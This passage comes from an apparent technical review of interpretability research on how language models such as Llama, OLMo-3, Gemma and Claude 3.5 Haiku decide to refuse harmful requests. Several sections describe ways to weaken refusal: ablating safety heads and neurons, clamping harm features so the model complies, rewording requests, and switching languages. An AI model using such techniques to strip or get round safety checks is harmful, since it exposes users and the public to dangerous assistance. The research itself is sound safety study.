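Normalisation can compensate for some of the loss even without a backup head. Before each attention or MLP step, a transformer rescales the residual stream, roughly by dividing it by its length. Suppose the stream is 3 along a refusal direction and 4 along another, perpendicular direction, so its length is 5. A later component then receives 3/5 = 0.6 along the refusal direction. If ablation reduces the 3 to 2, the length falls to √(2² + 4²) ≈ 4.47, and the later component receives about 0.45. It would have received 0.4 if the length had stayed at 5, so rescaling makes up for about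 a quarter of the loss.

A null result from ablating one head therefore doesn't show that the model doesn't use that head. The head may have a backup, its contribution may be one of several that are each dispensable, or refusal may be so far above its threshold that a moderate loss doesn't change the decision. Measuring the refusal logit difference helps only with the last case, because it can reveal a loss too small to change the decision.

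The restoration method can help distinguish the possibilities. A researcher ablates A but holds the outputs of all later components at their normal-run values, so no backup can compensate. In the example, B stays at 0.2 and the refusal logit difference falls by the full 2, which measures A's direct contribution (provided the final rescaling also stays fixed). If the effect is still zero, A does not write to the outcome directly, though it may influence refusal through the frozen components.

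Ablating several heads together is another check, because it can remove both a head and its backup. Chu and colleagues found almost no noising effect for Llama 3's detection heads. But when they zeroed the leading detection heads, refusal heads and safety neurons together, the model lost most of its resistance to adversarial prompts. Llama 3 therefore appears to depend on something in the combined set, although the test had no random control to rule out general damage to the model.

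The role of the six heads in Llama-2 is still unclear. Suppressing them left refusal intact, but backup heads may have compensated, or parallel routes may already have been active. Arditi and colleagues' patches show that the heads can cause refusal, but the strongest refusals required doubling the heads' normal output. To find out how much the heads contribute to an ordinary refusal, a researcher could suppress them on harmful requests and compare the later heads' output before and after. An increase would indicate self-repair. If the output stayed the same and still sustained the refusal, parallel routes would be the better explanation.

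## Patching only the harmfulness part of the activations

Swapping an attention head's whole output between the "bomb" and "model" prompts cannot separate the effect of harmfulness from the effects of topic or wording. Patching only the harmfulness part of an activation leaves the rest unchanged, so it can test that part separately.

### How a subspace patch works

A subspace consists of all the weighted sums of a few directions, and its rank is the number of independent directions. Patching along a single direction is the rank-1 case. In the general version, which Makelov and colleagues describe, the researcher replaces an activation's projection onto the subspace and leaves the perpendicular part alone:

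x′ = x + P(s − x)

Here x is the activation in the run that receives the patch, s is the activation from the other run, and P projects a vector onto the subspace.

Suppose an activation has three coordinates, for harm, other moral content and wording. It is (4, 2, 3) on a harmful request and (0, 0, 1) on a harmless one. The model's refusal score is harm plus wording, and its score for judging the request wrong is harm plus other moral content. Patching harmless values into the harmful run then gives:

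| Part patched | Change in refusal score | Share of full effect | Change in judgment score | Share of full effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | −6 | 1 | −6 | 1 |
| Harm | −4 | 0.67 | −4 | 0.67 |
| Harm and other moral content | −4 | 0.67 | −6 | 1 |
| Wording | −2 | 0.33 | 0 | 0 |

The restricted patches suggest that judgment and refusal depend on different parts of the activations, because adding the other moral content to the patch increases the effect on judgment but not on refusal. The full patch doesn't reveal this difference, since it lowers both scores by 6.

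The share of the full effect is the restricted-transfer coefficient:

R(k) = effect of the patch confined to k directions / effect of the full patch

R divides the effect of patching the subspace by the effect of the full patch, whereas the normalised effect divides by the difference between the two prompts' outcomes. An R of 0.5 means the subspace reproduces half the effect of the full patch, which may itself account for only part of the difference between the prompts' outcomes.

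Patching only a subspace of the activations can activate dormant routes, but the risk is greatest when researchers choose the subspace by optimising for its effect. Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, searched for such cases in unmodified models and found almost none in GPT-2 and the Pythia models. In Qwen2.5-7B, about 30% of the successes on a grammar task looked suspicious when an optimised search had to avoid the direction the model normally uses.

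### The rank sweep on OLMo-3

Reblitz-Richardson used the restricted-transfer coefficient to test whether refusal in OLMo-3 depends on harm alone or on moral content more broadly. The experiment used 42 pairs of similarly worded requests. In an illustrative pair, one user wants help embezzling an employer's funds and the other wants help handling them honestly.

After each patch, Reblitz-Richardson measured the activation's projections onto the refusal direction and a judgment direction at the template token where the answer begins. The judgment direction separates activations that precede approving moral verdicts from those that precede disapproving ones.

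The moral subspace came from pairs of morally loaded and neutral texts. Reblitz-Richardson ranked directions by how much of the differences between these texts they accounted for, then patched along the top 1, 3, 8 and 16:

| Rank | Judgment transfer | Refusal transfer, all 42 pairs (95% interval) | Refusal transfer, first 23 pairs | Refusal transfer, 19 new pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 0.03 (−0.01 to 0.07) | 0.01 | 0.05 |
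| 3 | 0.46 | 0.27 (0.14 to 0.48) | 0.31 | 0.22 |
| 8 | 0.59 | 0.22 (0.11 to 0.40) | 0.26 | 0.16 |
| 16 | 0.66 | 0.24 (0.13 to 0.41) | 0.27 | 0.20 |

The harm direction alone transferred 0.33 of the effect on refusal. Random directions transferred almost nothing at any rank.

Widening the subspace from 3 to 16 directions raised the transfer to judgment from 0.46 to 0.66, so the added directions carry information that the model can use. Transfer to refusal did not rise, and at rank 16 it was within 0.10 of the harm direction's, a tolerance set in advance. Reblitz-Richardson concludes that refusal in OLMo-3 depends on harm and not on the broader moral content that informs judgment.

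Separate patches on the first 23 pairs support part of this conclusion:

| Part patched | Change in refusal projection |
|---|---|
| Everything | −0.0833 |
| Moral subspace (rank 3) | −0.0282 |
| Harm direction | −0.0261 |
| Everything outside the moral subspace | −0.0636 |
| Random subspace (rank 3) | −0.0005 |

Harm probably accounts for less of the moral subspace's effect than Reblitz-Richardson infers. Reblitz-Richardson attributes almost all of the effect to harm because the single harm direction has nearly as much effect as the whole subspace. But with the harm direction projected out, the rest of the subspace still changed refusal by −0.0133, about half the whole subspace's effect. This is below 0.0238, the smallest effect the experiment could reliably detect, but its 95% interval excludes zero. The harm direction can still have nearly as much effect as the whole subspace because it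 lies partly outside the subspace, and some of its effect comes from that part.

### What the harm direction leaves out

A larger reservation is that the harm direction alone accounts for only a third of the full patch's effect on refusal, and about 76% of that effect lies outside the rank-16 moral subspace. Saying that refusal "reads harm" therefore identifies which part of the moral subspace matters but leaves out most of what determines refusal. The rest could be harmfulness encoded along other directions, the topic of the request, or its wording. These possibilities correspond to different causal graphs, and the rank sweep does not distinguish between them.

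The harm direction could also encode wording, because even closely matched requests differ in words. The embezzlement request mentions not getting caught, while its harmless counterpart mentions clean records. If many of the harmful requests contain phrases about secrecy, the harm direction will encode those too. Reblitz-Richardson describes OLMo-3's refusal as "harm-surface-keyed", which is consistent with this possibility.

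The label "broad moral content" is also uncertain. The first direction of the moral subspace captures 97% of the average difference between moral and neutral texts, yet patching it barely changes judgment or refusal. The 15 other directions, which add at most two percentage points to that figure, produce nearly all of the effect on judgment. They may encode kinds of moral content that largely cancel out when averaged, or other ways the paired texts differ.

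The contrast between the two curves is less certain than it looks in the table. Reblitz-Richardson calculated an interval for one version of this contrast, the difference between judgment and refusal in the share of the full effect that the moral subspace transfers. The difference was 0.21, with an interval from −0.07 to 0.39, which includes zero. The paper estimates that about 140 pairs would be enough to settle whether there is a difference. It relies instead on the plateau, because the refusal intervals at ranks 8 and 16 exclude the judgment values of 0.59 and 0.66. But this comparison treats the judgment values as exact, and the refusal interval at rank 3 includes the judgment value of 0.46. Both runs also use the same pairs for the judgment figures, so the 19 new pairs retest only the refusal curve.

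OLMo-3 is an awkward model for this experiment because it seldom refuses requests of this kind. It refused at most about 17% of the most severe requests on a scale of increasingly harmful intent, although it refuses more than half of the requests in some other harmful sets. The sweep measures a projection onto the refusal direction, so the results do not show that any patch changed a reply.

The study is a single-author preprint, and no other group has repeated the sweep. Reblitz-Richardson preregistered the analysis and published the amendments, which show that the conclusion changed as data accumulated. It was first that refusal relies on features outside the moral subspace (11 pairs), then that the moral subspace transfers less to refusal than to judgment (23 pairs). The current conclusion came from the rank sweep. This record makes the result easier to check, but suggests that a larger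 sample could change the interpretation again.

### The layer at which a model commits

Comparing models requires care in choosing where to patch. Once a model has computed whether to refuse, later layers may no longer use the harmfulness information. Patching it in those layers would then have little effect, even if it had determined the decision.

Llama-3.1 shows the problem. Reblitz-Richardson wrote 36 pairs of requests near the point where the model refuses about half the time, which left room for refusal to rise or fall. At layer 16, adding harmful content raised the refusal projection by 0.142, but removing it lowered the projection by only 0.014. The asymmetry between the two effects is

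A = (|effect of adding| − |effect of removing|) / (|effect of adding| + |effect of removing|)

which here is (0.142 − 0.014) / (0.142 + 0.014) = 0.82. In OLMo-3 the value at the same layer was −0.20. Llama therefore seemed to have a special tendency to hold on to a refusal.

Removing harmful content from Llama's activations had a consistent effect at layers 8, 12 and 14 (−0.12, −0.11 and −0.20), but the effect disappeared at layer 16. Reblitz-Richardson concluded that the refusal decision is fixed before layer 16 in Llama and at or after it in OLMo-3. When both models were patched at layer 12, the asymmetries were −0.28 for Llama and −0.54 for OLMo-3, which reduced the gap between them from 1.03 to 0.26. Llama's interval at layer 12 includes zero.

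Patching too late also makes the restricted-transfer coefficient meaningless, because its denominator, the full effect, is close to zero. The companion paper *Calibrating Interpretability Instruments Before Trusting Their Verdicts* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) describes discarding a result for Llama for this reason. Refusals that are already nearly certain cause the same problem. In an earlier set of pairs, where Llama refused 83 to 100% of the harmful requests, patches moved judgment consistently but moved the refusal projection erratically in both directions.

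Choosing an earlier layer solves one problem, but the experimenter must still decide which earlier layer to use. The companion paper also gives two values for removing harmful content from Llama at layer 12: −0.11 from the sweep over layers and −0.57 from a fuller run. Both are negative, but the size of the effect depends on details of the experiment.

### Results in other models

At layer 12, the moral subspace transferred much more of the effect on refusal in Llama than in OLMo-3:

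| Model and layer | Refusal transfer | Judgment transfer | Refusal transfer, harm direction alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-3, layer 16 | 0.24 | 0.66 | 0.33 |
| OLMo-3, layer 12 | 0.43 | 0.53 | – |
| Llama-3.1, layer 12 | 0.85 | 0.79 | 0.59 |

Reblitz-Richardson concludes that refusal in Llama draws on broad moral content, because its refusal transfer is as high as its judgment transfer and well above that of the harm direction (0.85 versus 0.43, both reported without intervals). But the harm direction also transfers more in Llama than in OLMo-3, so the role of broader moral content in Llama does not mean that harm matters less there.

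In a further check on Llama, directions built from harmful and harmless requests covered about 21% of the part of the moral subspace that drives refusal. Directions built the same way from positive and negative sentiment covered 24%. Reblitz-Richardson takes this as evidence that the moral subspace represents more than harmfulness. The overlap with sentiment also means that some of the "moral" transfer could come from the emotional tone of the text.

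In OLMo-3, the gap between judgment and refusal is 0.42 at layer 16 but only 0.10 at layer 12. Reblitz-Richardson still classifies the model as reading harm at layer 12, but the evidence is much weaker than at layer 16.

Qwen2.5-7B falls between the other two. Its refusal transfer was 0.54, compared with 0.38 for the harm direction alone, so refusal seems to depend on more than that direction. The gap to judgment was 0.12 (interval −0.04 to 0.25). Reblitz-Richardson classifies this result, which is based on only 19 pairs, as indeterminate.

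For GPT-OSS-20B, the evidence is only correlational, and Reblitz-Richardson has not run the patching experiment on this model. During the model's reasoning, its refusal direction had a much lower cosine with the part of the moral subspace unrelated to harm (0.13) than with the harm direction. The patching experiment may need more than one direction, since ablating the refusal direction from the end of the prompt changed only 4% of the model's refusals.

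GPT-OSS also seems to commit to refusing or complying at a different time. When Reblitz-Richardson inserted reasoning that described benign requests as harmful, the model refused all seven requests tested. Inserted reasoning also reversed refusals in about half of ten cases. The model had therefore not committed before it began to reason, so a patch at the end of the prompt would test only an early stage of its decision.

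### A harm signal that fades

In *Decided Upstream, Written Late*, Kompella and Mahajan (2026) report a result that seems at first to count against mediation by harmfulness. They studied Sarvam-30B, an open reasoning model for English and the major Indian languages. It is a mixture-of-experts model, in which most layers have many small MLPs, called experts, and send each token through only a few of them.

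The model often refuses a harmful request in English but answers the same request when it is written in another language. To find out why, Kompella and Mahajan translated pairs of harmful and harmless prompts into five Indian languages and computed a harm direction for each language by difference in means. At layer 11, the average cosine similarity was 0.90 between the English direction and the Indian-language directions, and 0.95 among the Indian-language directions.

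This agreement is some evidence that the directions encode more than particular words, since the languages use different words and mostly different scripts. The directions could still encode topic, which translation preserves. For example, a direction for "explosives" would also be similar in English and Hindi.

They then added the harm direction at layer 10 and used the logit lens to follow the log-probability of refusal tokens through the remaining layers:

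| Layer | Without the added direction | With it | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | −6.05 | −4.35 | +1.70 |
| 12 | −10.60 | −8.98 | +1.62 |
| 14 | −17.51 | −16.89 | +0.62 |
| 18 (output) | −38.39 | −39.70 | −1.31 |

The added signal made refusal more likely at first, but the effect was gone by the output. Adding it at several layers at once extended the effect by only one or two layers.

When Kompella and Mahajan instead added the same direction at every step of generation, the model refused 65% of the harmful requests it had previously answered (95% interval 50 to 78%) and only 4% of the benign ones. Random directions of the same length made it refuse about 13% of the harmful requests, so most of the effect was specific to the harm direction.

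As in Llama, the harm direction had much less influence when injected at later layers. In a separate sweep with repeated injection, it restored refusal in 93% of cases at layer 8, 80% at layer 10, 47% at layer 12 and 29% at layer 14. Kompella and Mahajan infer that the refusal decision is fixed around layers 11 and 12.

### Whether fading counts against mediation

If harmfulness led to refusal within a single forward pass, we might expect the first injection to raise refusal at the output. However, log-probabilities of −38 and −40 both mean that the model has almost no chance of producing a refusal token at that point. If Kompella and Mahajan took the measurement before the model had finished reasoning, the chance would be this low whether or not the model later refused.

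Injected signals also fade in experiments unrelated to refusal. *Detecting the Disturbance* (2025) found that the component of the residual stream along an injected vector shrank roughly exponentially over later layers. In *Stories in Space* (2026), the effect of steering along a happiness direction disappeared within a few layers when the researchers steered one layer, but lasted to the output when they steered a range of layers. The fading in Sarvam may therefore reflect how transformers respond to a brief disturbance more than anything specific to harmfulness.

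A signal can disappear along its original direction and still affect the output, because later layers may convert it into another form. *Small Vectors, Big Effects* (2025), a study of steering models to reason, found that the change produced by steering an early layer soon became nearly orthogonal to the directions that worked best in later layers. Yet steering at different layers improved performance by similar amounts. Sarvam's harm and refusal directions are also nearly orthogonal, so a harm signal would have to change direction to produce a refusal. But the logit lens, which measures effects on refusal tokens rather than along the harm direction, also showed no lasting effect at the output.

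*Information-Theoretic Design of Sparse Autoencoder-Based Steering* (2026) found that an injection at one token also has limited influence on the next, and recommends repeating the intervention throughout generation. A reasoning model produces many tokens before it answers, so a single injection is a weak test of whether harmfulness contributes to the refusal.

The repeated injection is better evidence that a harm signal can cause refusal, but it does not show how much harmfulness contributes to ordinary refusals. The added vector was about 27% as long as the residual stream, and it affected the reasoning tokens as well as the prompt. It may have led the model to write that the request was dangerous and then refuse in response to its own text. All the interventions increased refusal, so none tested whether the harm signal is necessary when the model refuses without intervention.

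Kompella and Mahajan conclude that the difference between languages is not a failure to detect harm, but their results do not rule out a partial failure. The harm direction was 37.4 units long in English and 22 to 25 in the Indian languages, so harmful and harmless prompts were further apart in English. If a weaker harm signal is part of why the model answers harmful requests in Hindi or Tamil, strengthening the signal should restore refusal, which it did.

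A researcher could make the test stricter by using the signal's natural values, setting the component along the harm direction at every generated token to its average in runs where the model refuses the same request in English. Repeating the experiment with the reasoning text held fixed would show how much of the effect passes through what the model writes. If refusal rose only when the text was free to change, the written reasoning would mediate the effect of harmfulness on refusal, and no patch confined to a single forward pass could detect that mediation.

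## Tracing refusal through sparse autoencoder features

A harm direction averages over many requests, so it can mix danger, topic and wording in unknown proportions. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) splits each activation into much smaller parts, which researchers can examine and patch separately. In principle, this lets them follow a refusal from a word such as "bomb", through any representation of harm, to the first token of the answer.

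### How an SAE decomposes an activation

An SAE is a small neural network that researchers train on the activations of a language model. It rewrites each activation x as

x = b + f₁v₁ + f₂v₂ + … + fₙvₙ + ε

Each v is a vector the SAE has learned, b is a constant, and each f is the strength of the corresponding vector on the current token. A vector and its strength together make up a feature. An SAE has many more features than x has coordinates, but its training penalises using many at once, so nearly all the strengths are zero on any one token. In common designs, strengths are never negative. Researchers usually name a feature after the text on which it is strongest, often with the help of another language model.

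The error term ε is the part of the activation that the features do not reproduce, and it can be large. In *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026), an SAE that used 50 of its 32,768 features at a time explained only half of the variance in the activations.

Suppose an activation is (4, 3) and its first coordinate carries harm. The SAE represents it with a harm feature that contributes (3, 0), another feature that contributes (0, 3), and an error of (1, 0). Setting the harm feature to zero leaves (1, 3), so a quarter of the harm signal survives. A mediation analysis counts the error as part of the bypass, so the effect of any harm information in it will look like an effect that doesn't pass through harm. Dropping the error doesn't solve the problem, because replacing the activation with the SAE's reconstruction changes the model's computation before the researcher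 edits any feature.

The features an SAE learns also depend partly on its random starting weights. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* compared SAEs that differed only in those weights. For one part of Llama-3-8B, SAEs with 131,000 features shared only 30% of them. A feature is therefore a candidate mediator that still needs a causal test, and a missing feature is weak evidence that the model lacks the concept.

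### Attribution patching

Patching features one at a time is slow. Yeo and colleagues used SAEs with eight features for every dimension of Llama-3.1-8B's residual stream, which comes to more than 30,000 features per layer. Attribution patching estimates all their effects together. If a feature has strength f in the run that receives the patch and f* in the other run, then

estimated effect = (∂m/∂f) × (f* − f)

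Here m is the outcome, such as the refusal logit difference, and ∂m/∂f is the rate at which m changes when the feature changes slightly. Two forward passes give the feature strengths, and one backward pass, the procedure that computes gradients during training, gives the rates for every feature.

The formula assumes that the rate stays constant all the way from f to f*. This fails badly when refusal is saturated. Suppose a refusal score equals 2f until f reaches 2, then stays at 4. The feature has strength 5 on a harmful prompt and 0 on a harmless one, and the researcher wants to know the effect of patching the harmless value into the harmful run:

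| Method | Rate used | Effect on refusal score |
|---|---|---|
| Actual patch | – | −4 |
| Rate at the harmful value | 0 | 0 |
| Rate at the harmless value | 2 | −10 |
| Average rate between the two values | 0.8 | −4 |

The last row uses integrated gradients, which Yeo and colleagues approximated by averaging the rate at ten points between the two runs. This corrects for saturation in a single feature, but the estimates can still be wrong when features interact. If the refusal score is the product of two features that both fall from 1 to 0, patching either one alone lowers the score by 1. Yeo and colleagues' formula moves the whole activation along the path, so each feature's rate shrinks as the other feature falls, and the estimated effect of each is only −0.5. Attribution patching is therefore best used to shortlist features for direct intervention.

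### Requests near the refusal boundary

In *Finding Features Causally Upstream of Refusal*, Lee, Breck and Arditi (2025) chose requests that Gemma-2-2B only just answers, because they suspected that on requests the model already refuses, the refusal signal would be saturated and its gradient would carry little information. They wrote three such requests, about a strategy for hugging a person, a laboratory experiment on a new bacterium, and getting a client to pay for a service.

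As the outcome, they used the projection onto the refusal direction at layer 15, at the last template token. They calculated its gradient with respect to the activations at layer 5, took the dot product with each SAE feature's vector, and added up the results over the tokens of the prompt. These features were among the top five for each request:

| Request | Features with the largest gradients |
|---|---|
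| Hugging a person | Sexual content, sexual violence, domination, forms of the verb "pursue", military attack |
| Experiment on a bacterium | Death, infectious disease, medicine, apocalypse |
| Payment from a client | Danger, scams, hiding, fakes |

Lee and colleagues then added individual features to the prompt tokens, usually at the highest strength each had reached in a reference set of texts. Gemma began to refuse, and its refusals matched the added features. With the infectious disease feature, for example, it warned of a dangerous pathogen, and with the scam feature it declined to explain how to scam people. Randomly chosen features had less effect on the refusal projection. For the hugging request, the features with the most negative gradients included ones for social gestures, farewells and greetings.

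This ranking leaves out the second factor in attribution patching, the difference in a feature's strength between two runs. A feature can have a large gradient even if it is inactive on the prompt, so the results identify features that could lead to a refusal, not necessarily those that do in normal use. Adding a scam feature probably also makes the model treat the question as one about scams, much as if the user had typed the word. That is consistent with a route through harmfulness, but adding the feature changes the apparent content of the request along with its harm.

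The "pursue" feature might respond to wording alone, and Lee and colleagues report no steering results for it. They call the study preliminary and acknowledge that they wrote the three prompts by hand and chose layer 5 arbitrarily.

### Refusal graphs in Claude 3.5 Haiku

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, traced longer chains of features in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model from Anthropic. They used a cross-layer transcoder, a relative of the SAE, with 30 million features to stand in for the model's MLPs. For each prompt, they held the attention patterns and error terms fixed and calculated how much each feature contributed to later ones. They call the resulting map an attribution graph.

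In one of their examples, a user asks Haiku for an advertisement for cleaning with bleach and ammonia. Haiku refuses because mixing them produces a toxic gas, but it will write an advertisement for either product alone. The refusal must therefore depend on the combination.

Their graph for a direct request for bomb-making instructions shows a combination of this kind in more detail:

1. The word "bomb" activates features for bombs and weapons.
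2. Together with the word "make", these activate features for making a bomb.
3. Those features activate others for requests about dangerous weapons.
4. Together with features for requests in a conversation, these activate features for harmful requests and refusals.
5. The features for harmful requests and refusals raise the score of "I", with which Haiku usually begins a refusal.

An intervention on a different prompt supports the second step. Haiku had written the word "bomb" but apparently had not connected it with the user's request to make one. When Lindsey and colleagues activated a "make a bomb" feature at that word, Haiku could refuse immediately. Activating early features that respond to "bomb" in general raised the probability of refusal to at most 6% and never made it the most likely reply. Refusal here depended more on what the user wanted to do with the bomb than on the word itself.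 But the evidence comes from a single prompt, and the researchers activated the "make a bomb" feature at ten times the strength it reached later in the same reply.

To look for patterns beyond single examples, Lindsey and colleagues estimated the connections between features across many contexts and built graphs for 200 harmful prompts. Several dozen features were consistently influential when Haiku refused. Features for particular dangers, which are also active in ordinary text, fed into features for harmful requests in conversation. Dictionaries trained only on pretraining text contained very few refusal features. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that a model learns about many kinds of harm in pretraining, and that fine-tuning connects this knowledge to a general signal for harmful requests. Weng and colleagues found that probes can already detect harmfulness in base models, which fits this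 account.

Lindsey and colleagues describe serious limitations of the graphs. They got satisfying insight from about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the published examples come from those successes. A graph describes the replacement model, so it is only a hypothesis about Haiku. Because the attention patterns are fixed, a graph cannot show why an attention head attended to "bomb". Some agreement between graphs and interventions is automatic, because the method guarantees the predicted direct effects in layers before a chosen cut-off. Lindsey and colleagues therefore regard changes in the model's replies as the best check.

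In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025), Chen and Lindsey describe a refusal that the graphs could not explain. Haiku answers "How do I detect a bomb?" but refuses "How do I detect a B O M B?", replying that it does not give advice about creating explosives. Both questions have the same harmless meaning, so the spacing must have caused the refusal.

Chen and Lindsey had first seen the problem in a similar prompt that spelled out the word. In its graph, features for "bomb" led directly to features for harmful requests, without any features specific to making a bomb. But the main "bomb" feature was more active on the ordinary question about detection, which Haiku answers, so that feature alone could not explain the refusal. Tracing the harmful-request features back led mostly to error terms. Chen and Lindsey speculate that spelled-out words resemble disguised requests from safety training,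 but they found no feature that represented this. A surface feature of the prompt clearly changed the decision, perhaps by making the model treat a harmless question as a harmful request.

### From harm features to refusal features

Yeo and colleagues tested the link between harm and refusal by intervening on groups of features in Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B. At each layer, they selected the ten features whose vectors most resembled the model's refusal direction. They then ranked these by attribution patching and kept the top 20 across all layers.

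Yeo and colleagues repeated the selection for seven categories of harm, including fraud, physical harm and adult content. Seven features in Gemma and ten in Llama appeared in the sets for all seven categories. They called these refusal features and the remaining features in each set harm features.

To test whether harm features influence refusal features, they multiplied the strengths of the harm features by −3. They then measured the refusal features at the template tokens at the end of the prompt, where these are most active. The suppression rate is the fraction by which their activity falls:

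suppression = (normal activity − activity after clamping) / normal activity

Clamping means forcing a feature to a chosen value. The results are averages over the seven categories:

| Model | Clamped features | Suppression of refusal features | Fall in probability of "I" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | Harm | 0.48 | 0.71 |
| Gemma-2-2B | Random | 0.05 | 0.06 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Harm | 0.51 | 0.37 |
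| Llama-3.1-8B | Random | 0.19 | 0.04 |

Clamping the harm features roughly halved the activity of the refusal features in both models. This is good evidence of a causal link, because changing one group would not have affected the other if they only shared a common cause.

The size of the effect is harder to interpret because the clamp changes features far more than would happen naturally. If a feature has strength a, multiplying it by −3 changes it by −4a. Setting it to zero, which is probably close to its value on a harmless prompt, changes it by only −a. If the response were linear, this smaller change would suppress the refusal features by about 0.12 in Gemma and 0.13 in Llama, but it may not be linear, so the true figures could be higher or lower.

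In a separate test on Gemma, Yeo and colleagues clamped the full sets of selected features at different multipliers and measured how often the model complied with harmful requests. The rate was 29% at −1, 68% at −3 and 75% at −4, then fell to 70% at −5. Accuracy on science questions fell from 73% to 69% over the same range, a sign of general damage at the strongest settings. They say they chose −3 to show a clear causal effect without much damage. Llama was more easily disrupted, and they used only −1 for it in their main comparison. The suppression test used −3 for both models, which may be why clamping even random features suppressed Llama's refusal features by 0.19.

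The random sets were a less demanding control than their size suggests. They were 100 times as large as the harm sets, but most SAE features are inactive on any given token, and multiplying zero by −3 changes nothing. If these SAEs were as sparse as the one that used 50 of 32,768 features, 100 random features would include an average of only 0.15 active features per token. A fairer comparison would use random features that are active on the same prompts, at similar strengths and in the same layers.

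### Holding the refusal features fixed

If harm features affect refusal only through the refusal features, freezing the refusal features should block that effect, much as restoring later MLPs blocked the effect of Weng and colleagues' attention patches. Yeo and colleagues also ran this test, without describing it as mediation. They clamped the harm features, froze the refusal features at their original values, and measured how often the model complied with harmful requests.

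This measures a controlled direct effect, with the refusal features as the mediator and m as their fixed value:

CDE(m) = Y(harm features clamped, refusal features at m) − Y(harm features normal, refusal features at m)

Here m is the value the refusal features take on the same prompt without intervention, so the controlled direct effect at m is also the natural direct effect of the clamp.

In Llama, clamping the harm features had little effect on refusal when the refusal features were frozen. The suppression test showed that the harm features do affect both the refusal features and the first token of the answer, so this result doesn't mean that they are irrelevant. Mediation predicts this combination of results.

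In Gemma, the harm features had a larger effect even with the refusal features frozen. Yeo and colleagues suggest that these features may also influence refusal directly, since many of the changes in Gemma's harm features occurred at the final template tokens. Alternatively, the frozen set may have left out some features that carry the refusal decision. The sizes of the sets may also matter. If each category had 20 selected features, the researchers clamped 13 and froze seven in Gemma, but clamped ten and froze ten in Llama.

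These tests do not show what share of the effect is mediated, because one measured the probability of the first token and the other measured compliance in the full reply. The paper gives the multiplier in the second test as 3, presumably a misprint for −3, since amplifying these features should strengthen refusal.

### What the labels "harm" and "refusal" cover

Yeo and colleagues assigned the labels by comparing categories of harmful requests with each other, without including harmless requests on the same topics. A feature that appears only for adult content might therefore respond to sexual vocabulary, and one that appears only for fraud might respond to words about money. Their example of a feature for risky behaviour is active on "overdosing", which could also occur in a harmless medical question.

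The definition of refusal features has the opposite problem. A representation that tracks whether a request is harmful, whatever its topic, should appear in all seven categories, so it would count as a refusal feature. One of Llama's refusal features has the automatic description "themes related to violence and the consequences of conflict", which sounds more like harm than refusal. The link that Yeo and colleagues found could therefore run from topic to harmfulness instead of from harmfulness to refusal.

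They also compared explicit harmful requests that the models refused with reworded versions that the models answered. The rewording was meant to preserve the meaning, but the features changed:

| Model | Fall in harm features | Fall in refusal features |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 49% | 73% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 10% | 40% |

In Gemma, the harm features appear to depend heavily on wording. Yeo and colleagues offer a similar explanation, noting that the rewording often hid harmful verbs and that SAE features tend to respond to particular tokens. In Llama, the refusal features fell much more than the harm features, so wording probably affects them without going through the selected harm features.

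A classifier test gives some support for labelling these features as refusal features. Yeo and colleagues trained one classifier on the refusal features and another on full activations, using only plainly worded requests. They then tested both on plain harmful requests and on reworded ones that the models had answered. In Llama, the classifier based on refusal features labelled 83% of the plain requests harmful but only 34% of the reworded ones, so its output partly matched whether the model refused. The classifier based on full activations labelled 97% of both groups harmful. It may have detected harm that the refusal features missed, but the test set contained no harmless requests, and a classifier based on random features also labelled almost everything harmful.

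Features can also have a narrower role than a label like "refusal" implies. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* compared refusals to answer factual questions with wrong answers. One feature was active on every refusal and on 49% of the wrong answers. It promoted "As", the first word of the refusals. The paper attributes the refusal direction's causal effect to this feature alone.

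Results from Khindkar and Povarova (2026), in *Refusal Register is Causally Steerable*, suggest that a feature common to many kinds of harmful request may still be specific to harm. They studied two kinds of prompt that Gemma-2-9B refuses, harmful requests and questions about the model itself, such as what its system prompt contains. For each kind, they found the 250 features at layer 20 that were most active relative to neutral questions, and set them to zero:

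| Features set to zero | Refusal of harmful requests | Refusal of questions about the model |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% |
| Harmful-request features | 55% | 100% |
| Self-reference features | 95% | 35% |

Setting the harmful-request features to zero earlier in the network did not weaken refusals of questions about the model, which suggests that these features do not include a mechanism needed for every refusal. However, other components may have compensated, and there were only 10 to 20 test prompts of each kind. Zeroing the self-reference features changed many explicit refusals into evasions, and few replies answered the question. At layer 31, removing harmful-request features did affect replies to questions about the model, which is consistent with a shared stage later in the network.

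Automatic descriptions of features are not enough to determine what the labels mean. Chen and Lindsey found features that seemed, from the published examples, to be specific to bomb-making. When they tried more varied text, one of these features was more active on a username containing "bomb" (115% of its highest value in the published examples) than on "How to make a bomb" (89%). The published examples had come from too narrow a dataset.

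### How the choice of features affects the result

The preselection step screens out irrelevant features, but it also limits what Yeo and colleagues could find. A simpler method chooses features by how much their activity differs between harmful and harmless prompts. Intervening on those features cut Gemma's accuracy on school mathematics from 62% to 23%, while intervening on features chosen with preselection and attribution patching together cut it only to 60%.

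A feature can influence refusal without resembling the refusal direction, because an MLP can respond to one direction in its input and produce another in its output. Preselection tends to exclude such features, including any harm features that work this way. The features it keeps are also hard to tell apart by direction, since the refusal features had an average cosine of 0.23 with the refusal direction and the harm features had 0.19. Yeo and colleagues acknowledge that the restriction may be suboptimal and that their small sets may omit relevant features.

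The text used to train an SAE matters as well. In *SAEs are highly dataset dependent* (2024), Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues trained two SAEs on the same layer of Qwen1.5-0.5B-Chat. Both had 32,768 features and saw 400 million tokens, but one used general text, mostly from the web, and the other used conversations with chatbots. They then looked for the feature in each SAE that was most similar to the model's refusal direction:

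| Training text | Where the feature is most active |
|---|---|
| Web text | On or near harmful words, such as "bomb" and "terrorists" |
| Conversations | On template tokens at the end of harmful requests |

The model was the same in both cases, so the difference comes from the SAEs. A researcher with only the first SAE might conclude that refusal begins with alarming words, while one with only the second might conclude that the model has a compact signal for harmful requests. The web-text SAE also needed more than 32 features to reconstruct the refusal direction better than a single feature from the conversational SAE did.

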